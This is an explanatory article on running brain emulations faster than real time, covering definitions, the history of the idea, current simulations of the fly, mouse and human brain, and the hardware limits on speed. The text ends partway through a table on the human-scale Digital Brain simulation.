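# Running brain emulations faster than real time and what speed alone buys

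## What it means to run an emulated brain faster than real time

A brain emulation is a computer model of a particular brain that reproduces its internal workings closely enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody has built one of a human brain. A human emulation would be software, so its speed would depend on the computer running it. On a fast enough computer, an emulated person might get through a day's thinking in an hour, or in a minute and a half, without any change to the brain's design. Roboticists, science-fiction writers and economists have speculated about such minds since the 1970s.

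### Emulation and simulation

The word "emulation" comes from computing, where it means running one machine's programs on another by reproducing the first machine's low-level operations. *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) applied the idea to brains. In that report, a simulation matches a system's outward results, while an emulation also matches the internal chain of cause and effect that produces them, at some chosen level of detail. Max Schons, who led a later survey of the field, told the Allen Institute in May 2026 that large language models are in a sense brain simulators because they replicate some human behaviour, but that they process information with a different architecture.

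Sandberg and Bostrom also give a stricter version. Write *x(t)* for the state of the brain at step *t*, *I* for its inputs and *O(t)* for its outputs. The brain then follows two rules:

*x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))* and *O(t) = g(x(t))*

A second system, with states *X* and rules *F* and *G*, simulates the brain if, given a matching start and the same inputs, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if *F* is also the same rule as *f*, once one translates between the two sets of states. The rules fix the order of the states but not how much time passes between step *t* and step *t+1*, so Sandberg and Bostrom count an emulation as successful if it behaves as the original does, "possibly with a speed difference".

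An emulation could never match the original brain exactly, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, with tiny initial differences growing until the two systems behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom require only that the model's errors be smaller than the noise already present in a living brain. An emulation that meets this standard does something the original might have done. A fast emulation should therefore be compared with the range of things the person might have thought, given the same amount of thinking time.

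How much detail a faithful model needs is still unsettled, and this affects speed because more detail requires more computation. The roadmap lists eleven levels, from large functional modules down to quantum interactions. The workshop's consensus fell between level 4, a network of simplified spiking neurons, and level 6, which adds the electrical behaviour of each part of a cell and its chemistry. To run a human brain in real time, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated about 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations per second at level 4, 10²² at level 5 and 10²⁵ at level 6. These are order-of-magnitude guesses. Counting arithmetic alone, a computer that could just run the level 5 model in real time could run the level 4 model ten thousand times faster than real time. Any estimate of an emulation's speed therefore depends on an assumption, stated or not, about how much of the brain the model can leave out.

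### Two clocks

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, or nerve cells, which signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes, through junctions called synapses. A computer model stores a set of numbers for each neuron and synapse, such as a voltage or the strength of a connection. Each time the computer updates these numbers, the model moves forward by one time step, often 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time. At that step size, one second of brain activity takes 10,000 updates. A computer that finishes them in one second is running the model in real time, and one that finishes them in a tenth of a second is running it ten times faster.

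Wall-clock time is the time that passes in the outside world. Subjective time is how long the biological brain would have taken to go through the same activity as the emulation. Calling this time subjective does not imply that the emulation has experiences. The speedup factor is subjective time divided by wall-clock time, so 1,000× means a thousand subjective seconds in each wall-clock second.

Simulation papers usually report the inverse of the speedup, called the real-time factor, where a value below 1 means faster than real time. The two are easy to mix up. Sandberg and Bostrom cite a simulation from 2000 that took 2.5 hours to compute 2 seconds of activity in cells from the cerebellum. Its real-time factor was 4,500, meaning it ran 4,500 times slower than real time.

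A single speedup factor describes a whole mind only if every process in it speeds up by that factor. This uniform speedup keeps the relative timing of the processes the same. Spikes are fast, but synapses also weaken or strengthen for tens of milliseconds after use, learning changes them over minutes to hours, and hormones and nutrients from the body act on the brain more slowly than spikes do. If the spikes ran a thousand times faster and the chemistry did not, the result would be a differently built brain that probably wouldn't work properly.

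The virtual body and surroundings that an emulation would need for long-term functioning must speed up too. Sandberg and Bostrom note that a slow emulation's environment could slow down with it, which divides the computing power the environment needs by the same factor. Likewise, a 1,000× emulation needs a world that runs at 1,000×, which takes 1,000 times the computing power. If everything sped up uniformly, only contact with the outside would reveal the difference in pace, though that doesn't settle whether life at that pace would go on feeling normal.

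Converting between the clocks takes one division.

| Speedup factor | Wall-clock time for one subjective year | Subjective time in one outside day |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1 year | 1 day |
| 10× | 36.5 days | 10 days |
| 100× | 3.7 days | 100 days |
| 1,000× | 8.8 hours | 2.7 years |
| 10,000× | 53 minutes | 27 years |
| 1,000,000× | 32 seconds | 2,700 years |

At 1,000×, an emulation would live through a forty-year career in about fifteen days. If a person outside hesitates for one second before answering its question, the emulation waits nearly seventeen subjective minutes.

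### A faster mind, and three other things

Software minds would have several advantages at once, and people can easily credit speed with the effects of the others. Suppose an engineering problem needs a thousand years of one good engineer's thought.

An emulation of that engineer running at 1,000× does the thousand years of work in one calendar year. A single mind does all of it, so the work of year 600 can build directly on the work of year 599.

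A thousand copies of the engineer at ordinary speed also supply a thousand working years in one calendar year. But no copy thinks for longer than a year, and the copies have to divide the problem and explain their results to each other. They may do as well as the single fast engineer if the problem splits into independent parts, but most of them will have nothing to do if each step depends on the last.

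A better-designed mind, such as one with a much larger short-term memory, might solve the problem in fifty years or in one afternoon, because it has thoughts that the engineer would never have had. Running the engineer faster produces thoughts sooner but does not necessarily make them better.

An emulation that ran at ordinary speed for a thousand years would have the same long train of thought as the fast one. It could also watch a forest grow or wait out an experiment that takes decades, which the fast one could not, but its answer would come a thousand years from now.

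Real emulations could mix all of these, and much of the early writing about them did.

### Where the idea came from

Sandberg and Bostrom trace the wish to move minds out of brains to J. D. Bernal's 1929 book *The World, the Flesh and the Devil*, but the best-known image of a fast upload comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec (1978), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, imagined a surgeon replacing a conscious patient's brain with simulations, about a hundred neurons at a time. The machine's "speed" control stays on "slow" while the simulations must keep in step with living tissue. Once the last tissue is gone, the patient turns it to "fast" and thinks a thousand times faster. Moravec called this a minor first step and expected more from copying and rewriting the program. Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, returned to the control and wondered whether boredom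 would incapacitate someone sped up a thousandfold. He proposed editing the mind to delay boredom, which changes its design as well as its speed. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, imagined a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly, and had little doubt that the prisoner would escape. He called this kind of fast thinking "weak superhumanity" (Nick Bostrom later called such a mind a "speed superintelligence") and asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight in a thousand years of dog life. The economist Robin Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, treated speed as something an upload pays for in hardware. He argued that a very high speed might not be worth the money at first, because co-workers and physical processes would still move at a human pace. Whole communities of uploads would gain by settling on a faster standard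 only as uploads came to make up more of the economy.

### What exists in 2026

Vinge's and Hanson's arguments did not depend on a working emulation, and none exists yet to check them against. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) is the first broad survey of the field since the roadmap. It estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. To meet its minimum standard, a model must cover nearly all of the brain's neurons, follow an accurate map of its synapses, account for the differences between cell types, and operate at the timescale of spikes.

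By that standard, the interesting work is on very small animals. The worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and researchers have mapped its wiring several times. Models that join its nervous system to a simulated body and surroundings reproduce basic behaviours. The adult fruit fly's brain has roughly 140,000 neurons, and models built on its wiring diagram have correctly predicted how neurons respond in circuits for feeding and grooming. The mouse brain has 70 million neurons, and the largest piece that has been densely mapped is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. The largest human piece is about the same size, or 0.00007% of the brain. Human-scale simulations have run on supercomputers, but they were tests of the machines and do not reproduce anyone's brain.

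The fly work drew wide public attention in September 2026, after the release of a wiring map of a male fly's whole central nervous system, which has over 166,000 neurons according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Hobbyists posted videos of virtual flies playing video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the code behind these demos and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". Most demos with available source code lacked a complete loop from sensation to movement. The creator of a demo in which the fly plays a rhythm game admitted that the demo had overtrained on a single track and made little use of what the fly saw.

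The field's main obstacle is a lack of data. A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect but reveals much less about what each connection does. To learn that, researchers need recordings of activity in the same brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that such paired datasets are rare. As of their survey, nobody had recorded at least 95% of any animal's neurons at single-cell resolution. The nearest attempts reached about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and half the neurons in the worm, typically sampling far more slowly than neurons fire. Many different model settings can also fit the same passively recorded activity, so experimenters have to disturb the circuit and watch the response to tell those settings apart.

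Computing is a smaller but still substantial obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human-scale simulation would need one to three petabytes of memory and about 10¹⁹ operations per second, with memory and the links between processors as the tightest limits. The Allen Institute says this would take an entire data centre. It also reports estimates that full emulations of the zebrafish larva and the fly are three to eight years away, and that emulation of a human brain is probably a few decades away.

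The speed of the first emulations depends on which of these obstacles is overcome last. If it is computing power, Sandberg and Bostrom reason, early emulations will probably run slower than the brains they copy. If it is scanning or modelling, ample computing power may already be available when the first good model is ready, and some of it could be used to run the emulation faster straight away. Hanson saw the same possibility in 1994, and thought it would give the first few uploads a strong lead over later ones because they could gain experience quickly. The shortage of data in 2025 points towards this second case. It is weak evidence about events several decades away, but it means that people cannot count on a long period of slow emulations to give them time to adjust.

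How much the spare hardware could speed up an emulation depends on engineering and physics. A thousand computers do not automatically run one brain a thousand times faster, because the brain's parts must keep exchanging signals, and those signals take time and energy. A second question is whether a person with a thousand years to work on a problem gets further than the same person with one year, and how often the work would stall waiting for the outside world. The third question is psychological. A mind at 1,000× would live through centuries in a few months, among people who seem hardly to move, and no human has ever lived that long or experienced time so differently from everyone around them.

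## The time budget of each simulation step

The neurons in a brain model do not affect one another until their spikes arrive, so many processors can each update their own share of the brain at the same time. The steps must run in order, because step 501 starts from the result of step 500, and adding processors does not allow different steps to run at once. Each step is tiny, and the processors have to keep exchanging lists of the neurons that fired.

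Adding processors is a good way to simulate a larger network. If an engineer doubles both the network and the number of processors, each processor has as much work as before, so the simulation runs at about the same speed. Computer scientists call this weak scaling. Speeding up an emulation requires strong scaling, where the network stays the same size and each processor simulates a smaller part of it. This works until the processors spend more time exchanging data than computing.

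### One simulation cycle

Most spiking network simulators repeat a short cycle. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) divides it into four phases: update, collocate, communicate and deliver.

In the update phase, each processor moves its own neurons forward in time. It adds the input due at that moment to each neuron's voltage and records a spike for every neuron whose voltage crosses a threshold. It then packs the spikes into a buffer, a step called collocation. Spikes are much alike, so the buffer only needs to hold the ID numbers of the neurons that fired.

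The processors exchange these buffers in the communicate phase. In the usual scheme, no processor starts the next cycle until the exchange is complete. In the deliver phase, each processor looks up the synapses that connect the neurons that fired to its own neurons. It adds each synapse's strength to a slot in the target neuron's queue of future input. The slot depends on how long the spike takes to travel. With 0.1 ms steps, a spike with a delay of 1.5 ms goes into the slot fifteen steps ahead.

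Schöfmann and colleagues ran this cycle on a standard test network that represents the neurons under one square millimetre of cortex, with 77,169 neurons and about 300 million synapses. Each neuron fires 3.2 times a second on average, so only about 25 neurons spike in each step. Each neuron has about 3,880 outgoing synapses, so a step requires about 96,000 synapse updates. The researchers used four Graphcore IPUs, which are machine-learning chips. Together the chips run 35,328 threads, or separate streams of instructions, so the average thread updates 2.7 synapses per step.

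With so little work per thread, chance differences in load matter. The researchers estimate that the busiest thread has between 5 and 14 times the average load, depending on how they assign synapses to cores, and every other thread has to wait for it. When they doubled the number of chips to eight, the simulation slowed from 22.7 times real time to 15.6 times at best.

### How the cycle limits speed

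The speed of the whole simulation follows from the length of one cycle:

*speedup = simulated time per cycle ÷ wall-clock time per cycle*

If the phases run one after another, a cycle's wall-clock time is the sum of all four. A cycle that covers one 0.1 ms step can take at most 100 microseconds (µs) when running in real time, and at most 0.1 µs at 1,000× that speed.

Messages between computers are slow on this scale. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes using LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer with more than 13 million processor cores, to simulate as many neurons as a human brain has. It reports that a message takes 1.07 µs to cross one link in LineShine's network.

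| Speedup factor | Wall-clock time for one 0.1 ms step | LineShine hops that fit into it |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 100 µs | 93 |
| 10× | 10 µs | 9 |
| 100× | 1 µs | 0.9 |
| 1,000× | 0.1 µs | 0.09 |

If every step must wait for one hop, the speedup cannot exceed 93×, even if the computing takes no time. Messages between distant parts of a large machine usually need several hops, which lowers the maximum further.

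Adding processors shortens only part of the cycle. Zenke and Gerstner (2014), in *Limits to high-speed simulations of spiking neural networks using general-purpose computers*, describe the run time *T* on *n* processors with a simple formula:

*T = α/n + β(n − 1) + γ(n − 1)/n*

The first term is the computing time, which falls as more processors share the work. The second is the time for the rounds of messages that pass data around a ring of processors, and it grows with each processor added. The third depends on the amount of data and levels off at γ. Some methods exchange data within groups that double in size instead of around a ring, which replaces *n − 1* in the second term with the base-2 logarithm of *n*, rounded up. With either method, *T* has a minimum above zero.

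In a made-up example that ignores the third term, a model needs 100 µs of computing per 0.1 ms step on one processor, and each round of messages takes 0.1 µs. One processor runs the model in real time. With a ring of 32 processors, a step takes about 6.2 µs, for a speedup of 16×, the ring's maximum. With 100 processors, the speedup falls to 9×. With 1,000, the messages take 99.9 µs per step and the model is back to real time. The doubling method reaches about 91× with 1,000 processors but drops to 50× with a million.

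Zenke and Gerstner ran a network of 4,000 neurons on several simulators, including their own, called Auryn. On a single machine with 16 cores, dividing the work among cores raised the speed about tenfold, with no further gain beyond 12 cores. When they spread the network over four such machines linked by Ethernet, Auryn became slower with each increase in the number of cores, and communication took up most of the run time.

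A faster network postpones this problem but does not remove it. Cremonesi and Schürmann (2020), in *Understanding Computational Costs of Cellular-Level Brain Tissue Simulations Through Analytical Performance Models*, calculated how three published types of brain model would perform on clusters with InfiniBand, a network built for supercomputing. Latency, the delay before each message arrives, always became the main bottleneck on large clusters, and past some point extra processors made the simulation slower. Bandwidth, the amount of data the network can carry per second, was never the main bottleneck, because spike messages are small.

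### The brain's own delays

Real spikes also take time to travel between neurons, so processors don't have to exchange spikes at every step. The minimum delay is the shortest time a spike takes to reach another neuron in the model. A spike on one processor can't affect neurons on another until at least that much simulated time has passed, so each processor can compute several steps before the next exchange.

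In most of Zenke and Gerstner's simulations, the delay was 0.8 ms, so the processors exchanged spikes once every eight steps. One LineShine hop per exchange would allow a speedup of up to about 750×, compared with 93× if they exchanged spikes at every step. The processors would still have to compute eight steps between exchanges. Zenke and Gerstner also tried delays from 0.2 to 20 ms and found that longer delays let the simulation make good use of more cores. But they doubted that delays as long as 20 ms were biologically plausible, and a faithful emulation has to use the delays of the brain it copies. In the test network that Schöfmann and colleagues used, the shortest delay is 0.1 ms, so the chips have to communicate at every step.

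Most connections have far more slack than the shortest one. A message that takes wall-clock time *L* to cross a connection with biological delay *d* arrives in time as long as the speedup is no more than *d/L*. In the simulation by Feng and colleagues, the average delay is 75.7 steps, the longest is 354 and the shortest is 1. Their software sends the urgent spikes first, then uses spare network capacity to send others ahead of time while the processors go on computing. This overlap hides most of the communication time, but only if the computing takes long enough. When they spread a half-brain model over all 18,432 of their nodes, each node had too little computing to cover the communication, and efficiency fell.

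The brain's layout also helps, because the shortest delays tend to be between neurons that are close together. An engineer can put neighbouring neurons on the same chip and use the network for longer connections. White matter fibres, which link distant regions, have delays of at least 1 ms. At 1,000×, that minimum becomes 1 µs, almost enough for one LineShine hop. But wherever the engineer divides the tissue, some close neighbours end up on different chips, and their spikes have to cross in a fraction of a microsecond.

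Longer time steps allow more computing time per step but reduce accuracy. Zenke and Gerstner compared simulations using steps of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.4 ms with a more precise simulator. The neurons' average firing rates agreed well at all three settings, but the regularity of their firing differed measurably at 0.1 and 0.4 ms. They also warn that overly long steps can make simulated neurons fire together when real ones would not. Steps longer than the shortest transmission delay would also deliver some spikes late. Nobody knows how much error of this kind a person's mind could tolerate.

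### Waiting for memory

Even within one machine, with almost no communication delay, the processors spend much of their time waiting for data. Delivering a spike takes very little arithmetic, often one addition per synapse. But the computer first has to find the synapse's strength, delay and target, and then the right slot in the target's queue. These can be almost anywhere in memory, and the computer needs different ones depending on which neurons have just fired, so it is hard to fetch them in advance. An ordinary processor also moves data in blocks of 64 bytes, even when it needs only a few bytes.

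Zenke and Gerstner measured how long each part of their simulation took as they added cores. The time spent updating neurons fell nearly in proportion. The time spent delivering spikes in the 4,000-neuron network hardly fell, and with many cores it rose. Above about 16 cores, delivery took longer than the updates. With 25,000 neurons, they could not exceed about five times real time across four machines, and much of the running time went to computing rather than communication. They suspected that the cores were competing for access to memory but did not test this directly.

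Calculations by Cremonesi and Schürmann support that suspicion. Their three models perform only about 0.1 to 0.3 arithmetic operations for each byte they move. If the data came from main memory at each step, all three models would use more than 90% of the available memory bandwidth on an 18-core processor well before every core was busy, so the remaining cores would add little speed. Simulators can reduce this problem by advancing one neuron through several steps while its data is in cache, which is another benefit of a longer minimum delay. This doesn't help with spike delivery, because spikes arrive unpredictably.

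Zenke and Gerstner concluded that going much beyond ten times real time would require special hardware. Their figure comes from a small cluster with 2014 Ethernet, so it is weak evidence about the limits of newer machines. But the two causes they identified still constrain current designs.

One remedy is to put the memory on the chip, next to the circuits that use it. A core on a Graphcore IPU can read any part of its own memory in six clock cycles, or about three billionths of a second. But this kind of memory takes up a lot of space. An IPU has a little under one gigabyte of it, and Schöfmann and colleagues needed four chips for their square millimetre of cortex. They store each synapse in seven bytes. At that rate, 170 trillion synapses, a common estimate for the human brain, would fill about 1.3 million IPUs, before counting anything else the chips have to store. All those chips would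 have to communicate, so avoiding the wait for memory this way makes the network problem worse.

### An estimate for a whole human brain

A 2026 memo posted on the forum LessWrong estimates what these limits mean for a human emulation. Its author wrote it with help from the language model Claude Opus 4.6 and calls the estimates rough. Claude did most of the work on the appendix, which contains the detailed hardware calculation. The memo is still useful because it shows enough of its arithmetic for readers to change the assumptions.

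In one of the reference models from the survey *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, each neuron has five compartments with their own electrical behaviour, and each synapse briefly strengthens or weakens after use. Updating every synapse at every step would take the survey's roughly 10¹⁹ operations per second, with 98% of them spent on synapses. But neurons in the cortex fire only a few times a second, so nearly all of those updates would change nothing of interest. Updating a synapse only when a spike reaches it, and using less precise numbers, reduces the total to between 3 × 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ operations per second, even with long-term learning included.

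After that saving, the number of chips depends on memory. The brain's data takes up 1 to 3.5 petabytes, depending on how many weak synapses the model can leave out. Holding it takes 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, Nvidia chips with 80 gigabytes of fast memory each, and the author uses 20,000 as the central figure. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, the emulation would cost about $40,000 an hour, with a range of $20,000 to $80,000.

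With the brain divided among those 20,000 chips, each chip holds 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 µs to update them once. A speedup of 10× allows only 10 µs per step, which is too short. A speedup of 5× allows 20 µs, which leaves about 9 µs for the synapses and the network. The author concludes that an emulation could run at up to about 5× real time. At that speed, an hour of the emulation's subjective time would cost $8,000, about 40 times what the author assumes for an hour of a senior knowledge worker's time.

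### How firm the estimate is

In the memo, all the chips synchronise at every 0.1 ms step. Careful placement of the neurons, or software that lets most spikes arrive later, could relax this requirement. The gain would be modest, because each step would still need 11 µs of computing. Even with instant messages, 20,000 chips could not run this model faster than about 9× real time.

The number of chips matters more, and it depends partly on how much the owner is willing to spend. In the central case, about 20,000 chips is the fewest that can hold the data. With ten times as many, each chip would have a tenth of the neurons and could update them in about 1.1 µs. One hop at LineShine's latency would bring the step to at least 2.2 µs, which gives a ceiling of about 45×. This machine would cost $400,000 an hour, but if it ran close to its ceiling, an hour of subjective time would cost only slightly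 more than on the smaller machine. It probably wouldn't get that close, since 200,000 chips cannot all exchange spikes in one hop and the calculation leaves no time for synapses. Still, the 5× figure is for the cheapest machine that can hold the brain, and a richer owner could buy more speed. Adding chips would not achieve 1,000×, because the neuron updates alone would need over two million chips, with no time left for messages.

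A brain emulation could fit on fewer chips if it used less memory. Feng and colleagues cut their simulation's memory use to 21.8% of the original by recreating each synapse from a random-number seed when needed instead of storing it. This works because the synapses in their model are random and never change. An emulation of a particular person would have to store the synapses, because they hold what that person has learned. The memo's central figure already relies on leaving out some weak synapses, which nobody has validated for a detailed brain model.

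By the memo's figures, 20,000 chips may be unable to run the emulation at even 5× real time. If each neuron fires once a second, the synapses cause about 11 petabytes of memory traffic per second in real time. The chips can move at most 60 petabytes per second, but the author expects scattered reads to reach only 10% to 30% of that, or 6 to 18 petabytes. Memory would then limit the emulation to between about 0.5× and 1.7× real time. Leaving out weak synapses might raise this to between 1× and 3×, while a higher firing rate would lower it. These numbers are hard to reconcile with the author's view that memory bandwidth is no longer a constraint, at any speed much above real time. Arranging the data so that each read fetches several useful synapses could help.

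The choice of neuron model also has a large effect. Once the computer updates synapses only when spikes arrive, most of the remaining arithmetic is in the neurons, so the five compartments account for the 11 µs. A neuron model with a tenth of the arithmetic would cut this to about 1.1 µs on the same chips, while a more detailed model would increase it. Of the three models that Cremonesi and Schürmann studied, the most detailed, which includes each neuron's branching shape, needs over 10,000 times as much arithmetic per neuron as the simplest.

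Purpose-built hardware would change all the assumptions except how much detail a mind needs. The H100's fastest circuits multiply large, dense tables of numbers, and the memo's author thinks a brain simulation cannot use those circuits. A chip designed for emulation could use that space for memory and for circuits that route spikes. Some researchers build each neuron as a physical electrical circuit, which removes the time steps. The BrainScaleS project designed such a system to run 10,000 times faster than real time, but each neuron circuit in its newer version has 256 synapses, far fewer than a cortical neuron has.

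Kauth, Stadtmann and colleagues (2020) give the most detailed plan for a faster network in *Communication Architecture Enabling 100x Accelerated Simulation of Biological Neural Networks*. They wanted to run a billion neurons at 100×, which allows 1 µs per step. Their design uses a million small computers, each simulating 1,000 neighbouring neurons. If each computer were linked only to those next to it, in an ordinary grid, spikes in the fastest fibres would have to cross at least 50 links in a single step. Each hop could then take no more than 20 nanoseconds, which they consider infeasible. Adding some long-distance links reduced the requirement to two hops per step. Each computer also waits only for those it is linked to, so the whole machine never has to stop at once.

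Much of the latency in a standard network comes from general-purpose communication rules, which add work at both ends of a link. With a simpler scheme, Kauth and colleagues measured 140 nanoseconds per hop on a commercially available circuit board. At 100 nanoseconds, two hops per step would allow a speedup of 500× if nothing else took any time. The researchers then allowed 500 nanoseconds for updating the neurons and included the limits of the cables. In their simulation of the network, the speedup was 81× with the cable capacity they had first calculated and 100× with 28% more.

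Nobody has built this machine, and the study leaves out the time it would spend waiting for memory. A billion neurons is only about an eightieth of the number in a human brain. But the design shows that a network can be several times faster than LineShine's without new physics, so the memo's 5× should not count as a general limit on emulations. A speedup of 1,000× is much harder. With two hops per step, each hop would have to take less than 50 nanoseconds even if computing the neurons took no time, and Kauth and colleagues put the practical minimum in 2020 at around 100 nanoseconds.

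## How fast brain simulations run today

Nobody has reported running a human-sized brain model in real time. Much smaller networks do run faster than the tissue they represent, and their measured speeds show how computing, memory and communication limit simulations in practice. Each measurement applies only to one network on one machine, and every model leaves out some of the biology.

### A square millimetre of cortex

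The most thoroughly timed brain model is the test network that Schöfmann and colleagues used, which has about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann published it in 2014, based on measurements from rats and cats. Earlier models of this kind had too few synapses per neuron, and nobody knew how much that distorted their activity. This model has a realistic number, but its individual connections are random, so it does not copy any particular animal's brain. In 2014, simulating one second of its activity took several minutes.

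*Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) traces how the model soon became the standard speed test for brain simulators. A run counts only if its neurons match reference data on how often, how irregularly and how synchronously they fire. Timing starts after the network has been set up and its activity has settled.

| Year | Hardware | Speedup factor |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 12 server nodes with ordinary processors | 0.41× |
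| 2018 | 1 graphics processor (Tesla V100) | 0.54× |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker, a machine built for simulating neurons | 1× |
| 2021 | 1 graphics processor (Titan RTX) | 1.4× |
| 2022 | 2 server nodes with ordinary processors | 1.9× |
| 2022 | 345 nodes of an IBM research machine | 4× |
| 2023 | 1 graphics processor (RTX 4090) | 3.7× |
| 2023 | 35 FPGAs | 20× |
| 2026 | 4 Graphcore IPUs | 22.7× |

Some of this progress came from software. In 2018, SpiNNaker, which links many low-power processor cores, ran the model 20 times slower than real time because its software spread the neurons badly over the cores. A year later, the same type of chip ran the model in real time.

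The IBM machine and the 2023 record-holder both use FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. The IBM team saved memory by generating connections from random numbers as needed. Kauth, Stadtmann and two co-workers set the 20× record with 35 FPGAs joined by extra long-distance links, a design similar to one they had proposed in 2020 for a far larger machine. At 20×, each 0.1 ms step of simulated time takes 5 µs to run. Senk and colleagues point out that programs for ordinary processors need longer than that just to pass messages between nodes.

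### Why eight chips were slower than four

Schöfmann and colleagues set the record in October 2026 with four IPUs, which took 4.4 µs per step. With eight, a step took 6.4 µs at best, so the speed fell to 15.6× real time. Perfect scaling would have cut the step to 2.2 µs.

The extra chips mostly sped up work that was already quick. Updating the neurons is easy to divide, but these neurons are so simple that updating them takes the smallest part of each step. Delivering spikes takes the most time, and how long it takes depends on the busiest thread. Spreading the network over more chips also means that more of the exchange has to cross between chips. The researchers attribute the four-chip record to a compact fit in memory and short communication paths. They expect larger machines to suit models that need more computing per neuron or whose activity stays mostly local.

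An emulation might well be such a model, since its neurons would probably be more detailed. Adding chips could then keep speeding it up for longer before communication became the limit. But the Graphcore result suggests that dividing the total work by the available computing power could overestimate an emulation's speed. That method predicts 45× for the eight-chip machine, which ran slower than that.

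The record also excludes some work that a user would have to wait for. Each timed run simulated 15 minutes of brain activity in about 40 seconds, but preparing the table that routes the spikes took another 130 seconds before the run. A user can save the prepared network and reload it, so the preparation time matters less for long runs. The timed runs also did not record the spikes.

Researchers are aiming for 100×, mainly because they want to study learning, which takes from minutes to weeks. At 22.7×, a day of activity in this small network takes about an hour to simulate, and at 100× it would take 14 minutes. Senk and colleagues write that running many simulations in parallel is often no substitute for running each one faster, because a researcher needs the result of one to decide what to try next.

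At 100×, each step must finish within 1 µs. A message takes about half that time over a modern InfiniBand network and five times that long over an older one. Graphics processors also need time to start each program they run. Senk and colleagues cite a minimum of 2.5 µs on one Nvidia system. GeNN, the simulator used for several of the graphics processor records, starts four programs per step, so the starting time alone would limit it to about 10×.

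Senk and colleagues also extrapolated from past results. On ordinary and graphics processors, the model's speed has roughly quadrupled for each halving of the chip's circuit size. If that continues, even 10× looks difficult without much better algorithms. SpiNNaker and the FPGA machines are faster for a given circuit size, and the same trend would take them to 100×. This projection is based on only a few machines and assumes that communication between chips keeps up. In the three years after the FPGA record, the top speed rose by little more than a tenth.

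### The fruit fly

The fly simulations use a real animal's wiring. In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) ran a published model of an adult fruit fly's brain with 140,000 neurons. The model reduces the brain's about 50 million synapses to 15 million connections by merging those that join the same two neurons. The rest of the model is very simple. All neurons follow the same two equations, every spike takes 1.8 ms to arrive, and connection strengths never change.

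Brian 2, a widely used simulator for ordinary computers, ran this model between 4.4 and 14 times slower than real time. The researchers then moved the model to 12 of Intel's Loihi 2 chips. Each core on a Loihi 2 stores its own neurons and connections and sends a message only when a neuron fires, so it does much less work when the network is quiet.

In one test, the researchers stimulated about 20 neurons that respond to sugar. Activity spread to a few hundred others, while about 99.7% of the network stayed silent. The chips simulated one second of this activity in 0.054 seconds, 18.6 times as fast as real time. In other tests, the researchers made all the neurons fire at random at a chosen average rate.

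| Activity in the fly model | Loihi 2, 12 chips | Brian 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sugar test (0.3% of neurons active) | 18.6× | 0.23× |
| All neurons at 0.5 spikes per second | 5.3× | 0.10× |
| All neurons at 5 per second | 1.05× | 0.09× |
| All neurons at 40 per second | 0.17× | 0.07× |

The same model on the same chips therefore ran anywhere from about 19 times faster than real time to 6 times slower. The sugar test had no background activity, so it is close to a best case for a living brain. The random firing tested only the workload, because the researchers made the spikes too weak to have much effect on the receiving neurons.

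Wang and colleagues also repeated the sugar test with time steps of 1 ms, which raised the speed to 81×. Each step took more than twice as long to compute as before, but there were only a tenth as many. The neurons' average firing rates still broadly followed the Brian 2 results. The longer step meant rounding the 1.8 ms delay up to 2 ms, which is a small change in a model with a single delay. In the cortical network, steps of 1 ms would remove many of the differences between delays.

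In October 2026, *FPGAFly* (Ye, 2026) simulated a larger fly model on one low-cost FPGA. The model covered the brain and nerve cord of a male fly, with 166,700 neurons and 25.6 million connections, and received a series of images of handwritten digits through 3,335 of its visual neurons. Over 2,000 tests, the chip took 86.8 ms on average to simulate 100 ms of activity, and 93.1 ms at worst, so it ran 15% faster than real time on average and 7% faster at worst.

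That margin disappeared when the input caused more activity. With a continuous all-white image, simulating 100 ms took 108 ms, and 5 of 28 artificial patterns also ran slower than real time in at least some tests. Even with one of the ordinary digits, about 8% of the steps took longer than 0.1 ms, although the quicker steps made up for them. These delays could cause trouble if the model were controlling a robot, and Ye plans to reduce them.

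Ye stored each neuron's state in 24 bits instead of 41 so that all the neurons would fit in the chip's own memory. Firing rates and overall activity stayed close to those of the more precise version, but only 42% of individual spikes matched. This low match doesn't necessarily mean the simulation failed, because even tiny rounding differences grow in a chaotic network.

### Monkey and mouse cortex

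Models larger than the fly brain but smaller than the human brain run well below real time. A model of the macaque's visual cortex joins 32 versions of the square-millimetre network, one for each visual area, and has about 4 million neurons and 24 billion connections. Three of the simulators compared on the square-millimetre network can run this larger model, but Senk and colleagues describe its speed as "far from real time".

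In November 2025, an American and Japanese team announced a simulation of the whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, one of the world's largest supercomputers. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* gives its size as almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. The program models each neuron as a branching structure of many compartments and calculates the voltage in each one. According to the blog post *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025), one second of activity took about 32 seconds to compute. The team used 145,728 of Fugaku's nodes, which is most of the machine.

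### Human-sized networks

The Digital Brain, from Fudan University in Shanghai, is the largest brain model with a clearly reported speed. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulation of 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics processors. Its speed depended on how often the neurons fired.

| Average firing rate | Time to compute one second | Speedup factor |
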